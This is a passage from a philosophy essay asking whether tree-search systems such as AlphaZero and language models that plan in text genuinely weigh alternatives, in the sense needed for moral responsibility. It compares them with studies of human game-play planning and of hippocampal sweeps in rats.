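This would rule out the planner that chose between stealing Carla's insulin and waiting, even though it tracks her welfare. It would also rule out one that had learned from real accidents to forecast injuries. Both might have a functional analogue of knowing that an action would hurt someone, but on Véliz's view they would not understand why that matters.

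One might object that a man who has never broken a bone can still be to blame for breaking Mary's arm. Véliz can reply that he has felt other pains and can imagine this one. Even people born unable to feel physical pain know what it is to be frightened or lonely. A proper test of her claim would need someone who had never felt anything good or bad but understood morality in every other respect, and it is hard to say whether such a person is possible.

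Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller hold that responsibility requires access to the relevant information, meaning that the information is available to guide action. It does not matter, on their view, whether having the information feels like anything. They cite Gray and Gray's 2007 study of how people attribute minds. Participants tended to credit simple animals such as frogs with experiences but not agency. They thought of God as fully responsible but without experiences like ours. Robots scored lowest for experience and moderately for agency.

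The study suggests that people can judge responsibility separately from experience, but it does not show that their judgments are right. God is also an awkward example, because believers may suppose that God understands suffering perfectly without undergoing it, and nobody has a comparable reason to suppose this about a chess program.

Véliz's argument is most plausible for Levy's requirement that the agent grasp the significance of her alternatives. It gives less reason to think that knowing an alternative exists requires a feeling, because a dispositional belief that one could leave a button alone need not feel like anything. AlphaZero has trouble meeting the knowledge part of the requirement mainly because it can do so little with its entries.

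### Answering for a choice

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) asks for reflective self-consciousness, the capacity to make up one's own mind and to revise one's beliefs and intentions for reasons. This differs from access, and he distinguishes it from the basic awareness involved in having any experience.

A woman who is asked whether she believes a food truck is closed normally looks at the truck rather than examining her own mind. If the window is shut, she commits herself to the claim that the truck is closed, and she ought to withdraw that claim if the window reopens. A cat that has learned to associate the sound of a tin opener with food also expects something to happen, but Rousse says it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence that somebody is preparing food.

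He lists six capacities that make up this kind of answerability. A person can guide herself by the norms of a practice or withdraw from them. She can form commitments about what is true, keep them over time, and notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence. She is motivated to revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and she can explain all this to other people when they ask.

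AlphaZero has at most fragments of these capacities. It follows the rules of chess but cannot withdraw from them. Its values are forecasts about the game, but it keeps only those in the branch the players follow. Rousse's fifth capacity is the most interesting comparison, because the search constantly changes its estimates.

In the earlier example, C's mean fell from 0.40 to 0.35 after one more simulation. Rousse would ask whether the program revised an earlier claim because it was wrong, or merely updated its state in response to a new input. The search has no step that distinguishes the two. It averages the new value with the old one the same way whether the old one was a blunder or a reasonable estimate.

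Training comes closer, because it corrects the network's forecasts against actual results. But it corrects the forecast that the current network makes for a recorded position, not the one that misled the program during the game. A person who says "I was wrong about that", by contrast, is referring to something she used to believe.

Rousse accepts that people mostly act without deliberating. He requires only that they be able to step back when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them. AlphaZero can never do this, because it can't take a challenge as input.

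This is still too strict a test of awareness of alternatives alone. A three-year-old who takes a biscuit may know that she could have left it, although she can't explain her reasons or examine her beliefs for conflicts. Answerability seems to matter more to whether she is a fully responsible agent than to what she was aware of.

### Searching in text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose options are easier to inspect. The system uses a language model called MAV, trained on board games recorded as text. Given a chess position, MAV writes out legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that a move leads to. On chess puzzles, 99.9 per cent of the moves it recommended were legal, compared with 99.6 per cent on randomly generated positions unlike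 any that occur in normal play.

The researchers added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program builds a tree much as AlphaZero does, and calls the language model to evaluate positions. In internal search, the model writes the tree itself, as one long text that ends with its choice of move. The researchers trained it to do this by converting search trees into text, using Stockfish's evaluations for chess, and training the model to produce similar text.

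More external search made the model stronger at chess.

| External simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are inaccurate because those versions would be too slow for the fast games on which the scale is based. With internal search, the model also played better as it wrote out larger trees, though the largest they tested went only two moves ahead and covered four moves at a time.

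External and internal search differ in what the language model can use. In external search, the model evaluates each position separately, without access to the tree. The whole system compares moves, but the model can't use the comparison. In internal search, the model writes each new piece of text based on what it has already written, so its evaluation of one move can affect what it writes about any later one. This makes the text a little like a workspace.

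In one example, the model first gave its highest score to a move to d6. It then wrote out the three most promising moves and the replies to them, and instead chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. Schultz and colleagues say this suggests the model can correct itself.

This looks more like Rousse's idea of revision than a change in AlphaZero's averages does. The first evaluation, the evidence against it and the new choice all remain in the text, where the model can use them and a reader can check them. But the researchers trained the model to write in this order. On 5,980 positions from existing games, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time. A model could learn that format without being motivated to correct its mistakes.

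The text also has limits as an explanation. It gives only a move, a position and a score for each option, so a reader can see that the model preferred g6 to d6 but not why d6 scored worse. The reader cannot ask the model either, because Schultz and colleagues trained their models only on games and the models cannot hold a conversation. The researchers see no fundamental obstacle to combining game-playing and conversation in a larger model.

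Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write in ordinary language. A user can ask why R1 dropped an approach, or point out that one of its options would hurt somebody. The model can consider the objection in the same text as the options, so no operator has to turn it into a list of forbidden moves. AlphaZero could not connect the shock to its entry for c6 in this way.

A good answer would not prove that the model had been aware of the alternative when it chose, because it writes the answer afterwards and might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. The written options might also have had no effect on the choice, like Jones's belief about Black. Researchers could test this by changing the score beside one option, or deleting the option, and letting the model continue from there. If its choice changed in the appropriate way, the written options were probably affecting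 it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an option missing from a language model's text had no effect on its choice. The model may compare options internally and write down only the one it chose, just as a person may consider lying and then tell the truth without mentioning it.

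## Whether human and animal planning is also tree search

When a person considers lying and then tells the truth, something in her brain compares the two options, and psychologists have long suspected that it does so by tree search. If they are right, it would be odd to say that AlphaZero's search only functions like weighing alternatives, since people would be weighing alternatives the same way.

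1. When people weigh alternatives, their brains run an algorithm similar to AlphaZero's search.
2. Running that algorithm is what makes the process weighing.
3. So AlphaZero weighs alternatives too.

Experiments can test the first premise, but they can't settle the second alone, because it is a claim about what weighing is. Even if the argument fails, AlphaZero might weigh alternatives by a method that no brain uses.

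*Models of morality* (2013) comes close to asserting the first premise. It describes a brain system that builds a tree of actions and outcomes and searches it for the actions with the best results. But it also describes two systems that don't use a tree. One favours actions that have turned out well before in similar situations, and the other automatically draws people towards pleasant things and away from unpleasant ones. The first premise can therefore be true only of some decisions. For example, John might have left the button alone simply because pressing strange buttons had got him into trouble before.

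### People playing games

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move, and published the results in 1946. Their reports sound like a tree search. A player would name a move, follow a few likely replies, try a different move, and often come back to the first one to follow it further. The best players chose better moves than other experienced players but did not seem to look much further ahead.

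But players can report only the steps they notice, and talking aloud may make their thinking more orderly than usual. Researchers have also struggled to build models that predict an individual's chess moves, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still leaves plenty to plan, with about 12 million billion possible positions.

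Their model of a player scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and multiplying each count by a weight. It then repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, a move for Black starts with a score of 2.3. White has three replies, and the worst one for Black lowers the move's score to 0.3, so the model compares the move with the alternatives again. The model discards moves that look poor from the start. It also makes mistakes, because the researchers added random errors to its scores and made it overlook some patterns.

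The researchers fitted the model to each participant's moves and tested it in several ways.

| What the researchers tested | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a player's next move | 40 | 40.8% correct |
| Predicting which of two moves a player prefers | 40 | 58.6% correct |
| Predicting how a player rates positions | 40 | Correlation of 0.38 |
| Predicting how long a player takes | 40 | Correlation of 0.35 |
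| Predicting where a player looks | 10 | Correlation of 0.54 |
| Whether observers can tell the model's games from people's | 30 | 55.4% correct |

With 20 empty squares, a random guess at the next move would be right only 5 per cent of the time. The other results are more modest, since a random guess between two moves would be right half the time, and a perfect correlation would be 1.

In another experiment, 30 people improved by about 90 rating points over five sessions. According to the model, they gained 36 points by planning further ahead and 46 by overlooking less. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents it as a contribution to the debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that the two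 work together, because a player who recognises patterns faster has time to evaluate more positions.

This supports the first premise only if "similar" is meant fairly loosely. The model has nothing like AlphaZero's visit counts. If people play the way the model does, they search more like the 2017 version of Stockfish, which used minimax with weighted features, than like AlphaZero.

### The branches people leave out

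Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied how people reduce a search tree to a manageable size. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves, so they had up to 256 sequences to consider. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

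In the group that could lose only 70 at a time, taking this loss was sometimes worthwhile because it led to the gain of 140. The volunteers took the loss when they had three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a sequence of five, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed.

A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of the volunteers' choices. A model that tended to stop searching a branch at a large loss predicted 91 per cent. The volunteers stopped at large losses about as often when this cost them money as when it did not, so the researchers regard the habit as a reflex.

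The better model also took into account that volunteers were drawn to boxes that had led to rewards before. In one box, volunteers with one move left could either gain 20 or lose 20. They chose the loss about 40 per cent of the time, apparently because that move often led to a large reward when they had another move to follow it. AlphaZero's prior can similarly mislead a short search by favouring a move that usually works, even in a position where it doesn't.

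These findings suggest that AlphaZero could be weighing its moves even though fixed rules determine which ones it examines. Reflexes seem to determine part of what people examine, and the volunteers were surely still weighing their options.

### Rats at a fork in a maze

Rats sometimes pause at a fork in a maze and turn towards one path and then the other before choosing. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes the psychologist Edward Tolman's explanation that the rat samples the outcome of each path in memory. Rats don't pause like this when they first meet a task. They do it often while they are improving, and stop doing it once they nearly always choose correctly. McCarthy gave a similar account of human practice.

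Researchers can look for this sampling in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells are each active when the rat is in a particular place, so a recording from enough of them shows which place the brain is representing, even if the rat is somewhere else. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded these cells while rats made decisions in T-shaped mazes. The represented place moved ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other.

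This looks much like two simulations in a search tree. Johnson and Redish had not investigated whether their sweeps came in any fixed order, according to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) then found a more regular pattern, in which the two paths alternated in time with a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second.

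The regular alternation of the sweeps between left and right is a problem for the idea that they are a form of planning. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded 16 rats looking for scattered food in an open square with no forks, and the sweeps still alternated. They also extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during sleep.

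*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, September 2026) showed how such sweeps could be mistaken for a comparison of two paths. The researchers simulated sweeps that pointed 20 degrees to the left and right of a rat's heading, regardless of the maze's shape. When they decoded the resulting activity as places in the maze, the sweeps seemed to run down the left and right arms in turn. In recordings from real rats, the alternation also occurred on the way back, when the correct path was fixed, and at corners with only one way to go.

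Another study from 2026, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, supports the older interpretation. Its maze separated the direction of the goal from the directions the rat was facing and moving. The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal, and did so more strongly before correct choices. Both findings could be right if rats automatically scan to either side and a goal can redirect the scan.

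The hippocampus also replays sequences of places in short bursts, often while a rat is resting or eating. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, tested whether rats use these replays to plan. Four rats searched for the one arm of an eight-armed maze that gave a large reward, and returned to it until the reward moved. They had to wait 2 to 20 seconds before each choice, which gave them time to plan.

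The arms that a rat replayed had no reliable connection with the arm it chose next. They were mostly arms that had given rewards in the past or that the rat had not visited recently. Loren Frank, one of the researchers, says in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) that they saw no evidence that replay contributed to the next choice. The article adds that replay might still help planning by keeping a map of important places up to date.

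The evidence from people is more favourable to planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation* (2026) reports that a slow brain rhythm became stronger while people looked at the location they had to reach. This links the rhythm to route planning, but a person could plan one route without comparing it with another.

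Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with a damaged hippocampus made worse choices in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. But these rats may simply have forgotten where the food was.

At most, the recordings show that a rat's brain represents places the rat might go. Tree search also requires scoring each path and choosing by comparing the scores. Two sweeps might be two successive predictions, each of which the rat treats as what will happen, as Leahy and Carey suggest young children do with the forked tube.

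### What a good fit can show

A search model might predict what people do even if they plan by some other method, just as a meteorologist's program can predict rain by solving equations even though the physical process that produces rain involves no such calculation.

Van Opheusden and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing their model with 22 others, including some that lacked one of its parts. They needed tree search to predict people's choices well, which counts against the idea that players simply respond to patterns. Response times and eye movements are also better evidence than moves alone. A table of stored moves could produce the same moves as a search, but if players used one, we would have no reason to expect them to take longer over positions that need a larger tree.

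Much about the process remains uncertain. The model fits best when it looks four to six moves ahead, which is further than the players reported looking. But it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and a version that stops earlier gives a lower estimate of depth. The players' choices don't show when the search should stop. The researchers describe their model as a simple representative of a class of models, so the results don't single out one algorithm. They suggest testing this more directly by checking whether brain activity follows the changing value of the current position while a player thinks.

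A convincing case for animal planning can weaken with further evidence, as it did for Betty, a crow described in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021). Betty needed a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. After another crow flew off with the hooked wire, she bent a straight one and used that. She had never seen wire before the experiments, and one researcher thought she might understand what hooks are for. But she sometimes bent one end of a tool and then tried to use the other, and biologists later found that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools. She may have planned the solution, or partly followed an evolved routine.

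A weaker form of the first premise holds for people playing games. They seem to look ahead along several lines of play and compare the results. There is much less evidence that they do this when deciding whether to break a promise.

### Whether the algorithm is what makes it weighing

The second premise now has to apply to this looser similarity. If weighing required AlphaZero's procedure, with its priors and visit counts, the evidence would give no reason to think that people weigh anything. If looking ahead and comparing results is enough, AlphaZero weighs alternatives, and so do Deep Blue and the robot that predicts who will fall into a hole. McCarthy would probably accept that, since he counts even a tic-tac-toe program as choosing.

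Daniel Dennett defends a similar conclusion in MIT Technology Review (2007), ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He disputes the claims that machines play chess in an entirely different way from human beings, or don't really play it at all. As far as anyone knows, he says, Kasparov's brain is also a "massively parallel search engine", with excellent ways of ignoring unlikely branches. Kasparov could skip large parts of the tree that Deep Blue had to search, but Dennett doesn't think this means he chose moves in a different way. Dennett also rejects the appeal to intuition, because saying that Kasparov relied on it only means he doesn't know how he arrived at the move.

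Dennett also answers the complaint that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its thinking in advance, pointing out that Kasparov had likewise inherited an enormous amount of analysis from other players, coaches and books.

Dennett's reply works well against anyone who simply assumes that the two methods are different, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they are the same. He argues that neurons know nothing about chess, so any work they do must involve brute force of some kind. That is equally true of the neurons that keep Kasparov breathing, and since breathing isn't a search, brute force in this sense doesn't imply search.

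Halina tests AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for animals. One standard is whether an animal can work out a solution in its head before acting. For example, some ravens can get food on their first attempt when it hangs from a long string. They pull up a length of string, stand on it and pull again. Psychologists who credit these ravens with insight suppose the birds simulated the steps beforehand.

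Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search meets this standard. The program examines moves without committing to them, and it can reject a move because of the positions that follow from it. It can also evaluate a move it has never tried in a real game. If the most-visited move at the end of a search doesn't also have a high value, AlphaGo keeps searching.

The other standard is whether an animal can apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar problem, and AlphaGo doesn't meet it. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board. A human player can take this into account as soon as she hears the rule, but AlphaGo can't play the game successfully. Halina says the same limitation applies to AlphaZero, which can learn several games but must train separately for each and can't carry over what it has learned.

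AlphaGo would run the same search in Tibetan Go as in ordinary Go, but it would fail because its knowledge would not fit that game. What a search achieves depends partly on the knowledge it uses, which is a good reason to reject the second premise as it stands. Similarly, one sorting procedure can put books in alphabetical order or patients in order of how urgently they need surgery. It determines who waits for treatment only in the second case, even though the sorting itself is the same in both.

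The knowledge also matters for blame. A human player who knew that the chessboard was wired to shock somebody might compare her moves just as AlphaZero does, but with the shock in mind.

### What the search models leave out

The experiments in which people look most like search programs also give those people a fixed goal. In four-in-a-row the goal is to win, and the volunteers moving between boxes had to earn as much as possible. But people can change their goals. Van Opheusden and colleagues recruited their first 40 players in pairs, who met before they played. Suppose a player had noticed that her opponent was upset and decided to let him win. The model would have counted her weak moves as oversights or random errors, although she had thought about them more carefully than usual.

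A defender of the argument could add a player's choice of goal to the tree, with one branch for trying to win and another for being kind. The search would then need another standard to compare winning with being kind. Perhaps people have such a standard and use it to search without realising. None of these models includes one, so their success is not evidence that people choose their goals by search.

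People can also change how they understand a problem. In an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, which Halina describes, participants get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the lit candle to a wall. Few of them think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf. Someone who sees the box only as a container could search through every way of using the tacks and the candle without finding the answer. She has to add using the box as a shelf to her options before a search can help.

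Halina does credit AlphaGo with changing how people think about Go. Players used to learn that "the second line is the route to defeat", for example, but AlphaGo sometimes plays along it repeatedly with success. AlphaGo itself had no such belief to overcome, because it could place a stone on any legal point from the beginning.

Finally, people can reject the options in front of them. Dennett makes an exception for draws and resignations, which he says connect chess with a world where "there are things more important than chess". A player might offer a draw because she is bored, or because her daughter is waiting outside. Dennett notes that an arbitrary rule can imitate such decisions, and AlphaZero's resignation rule seems to be a rule of this kind. In the four-in-a-row study, players could offer each other draws, but the researchers removed the draw button for games against the computer.

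Whether someone meets Levy's requirement can depend on this ability. Suppose a company tells a manager to dismiss one of two employees, and dismissing either would be wrong. If she compares only the two dismissals, she won't find a permissible option, however carefully she looks ahead. She finds one when she asks whether she has to dismiss anyone. A planner given the same two options could compare them as well as she does without ever considering whether a dismissal is necessary.

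Still, most weighing is simpler than this. A traveller choosing between two trains is weighing alternatives, even though she rarely questions her goals or looks for a third way to travel. So lacking these abilities doesn't make AlphaZero's comparison a mere imitation. The traveller and the program are partly alike, since both follow several options forward and let the results affect the choice. But the evidence for a common algorithm is too loose to show that they carry out the same process, and search is only part of what the traveller does. She also believes that she could take either train, and none of these experiments tested whether a search can produce that belief.
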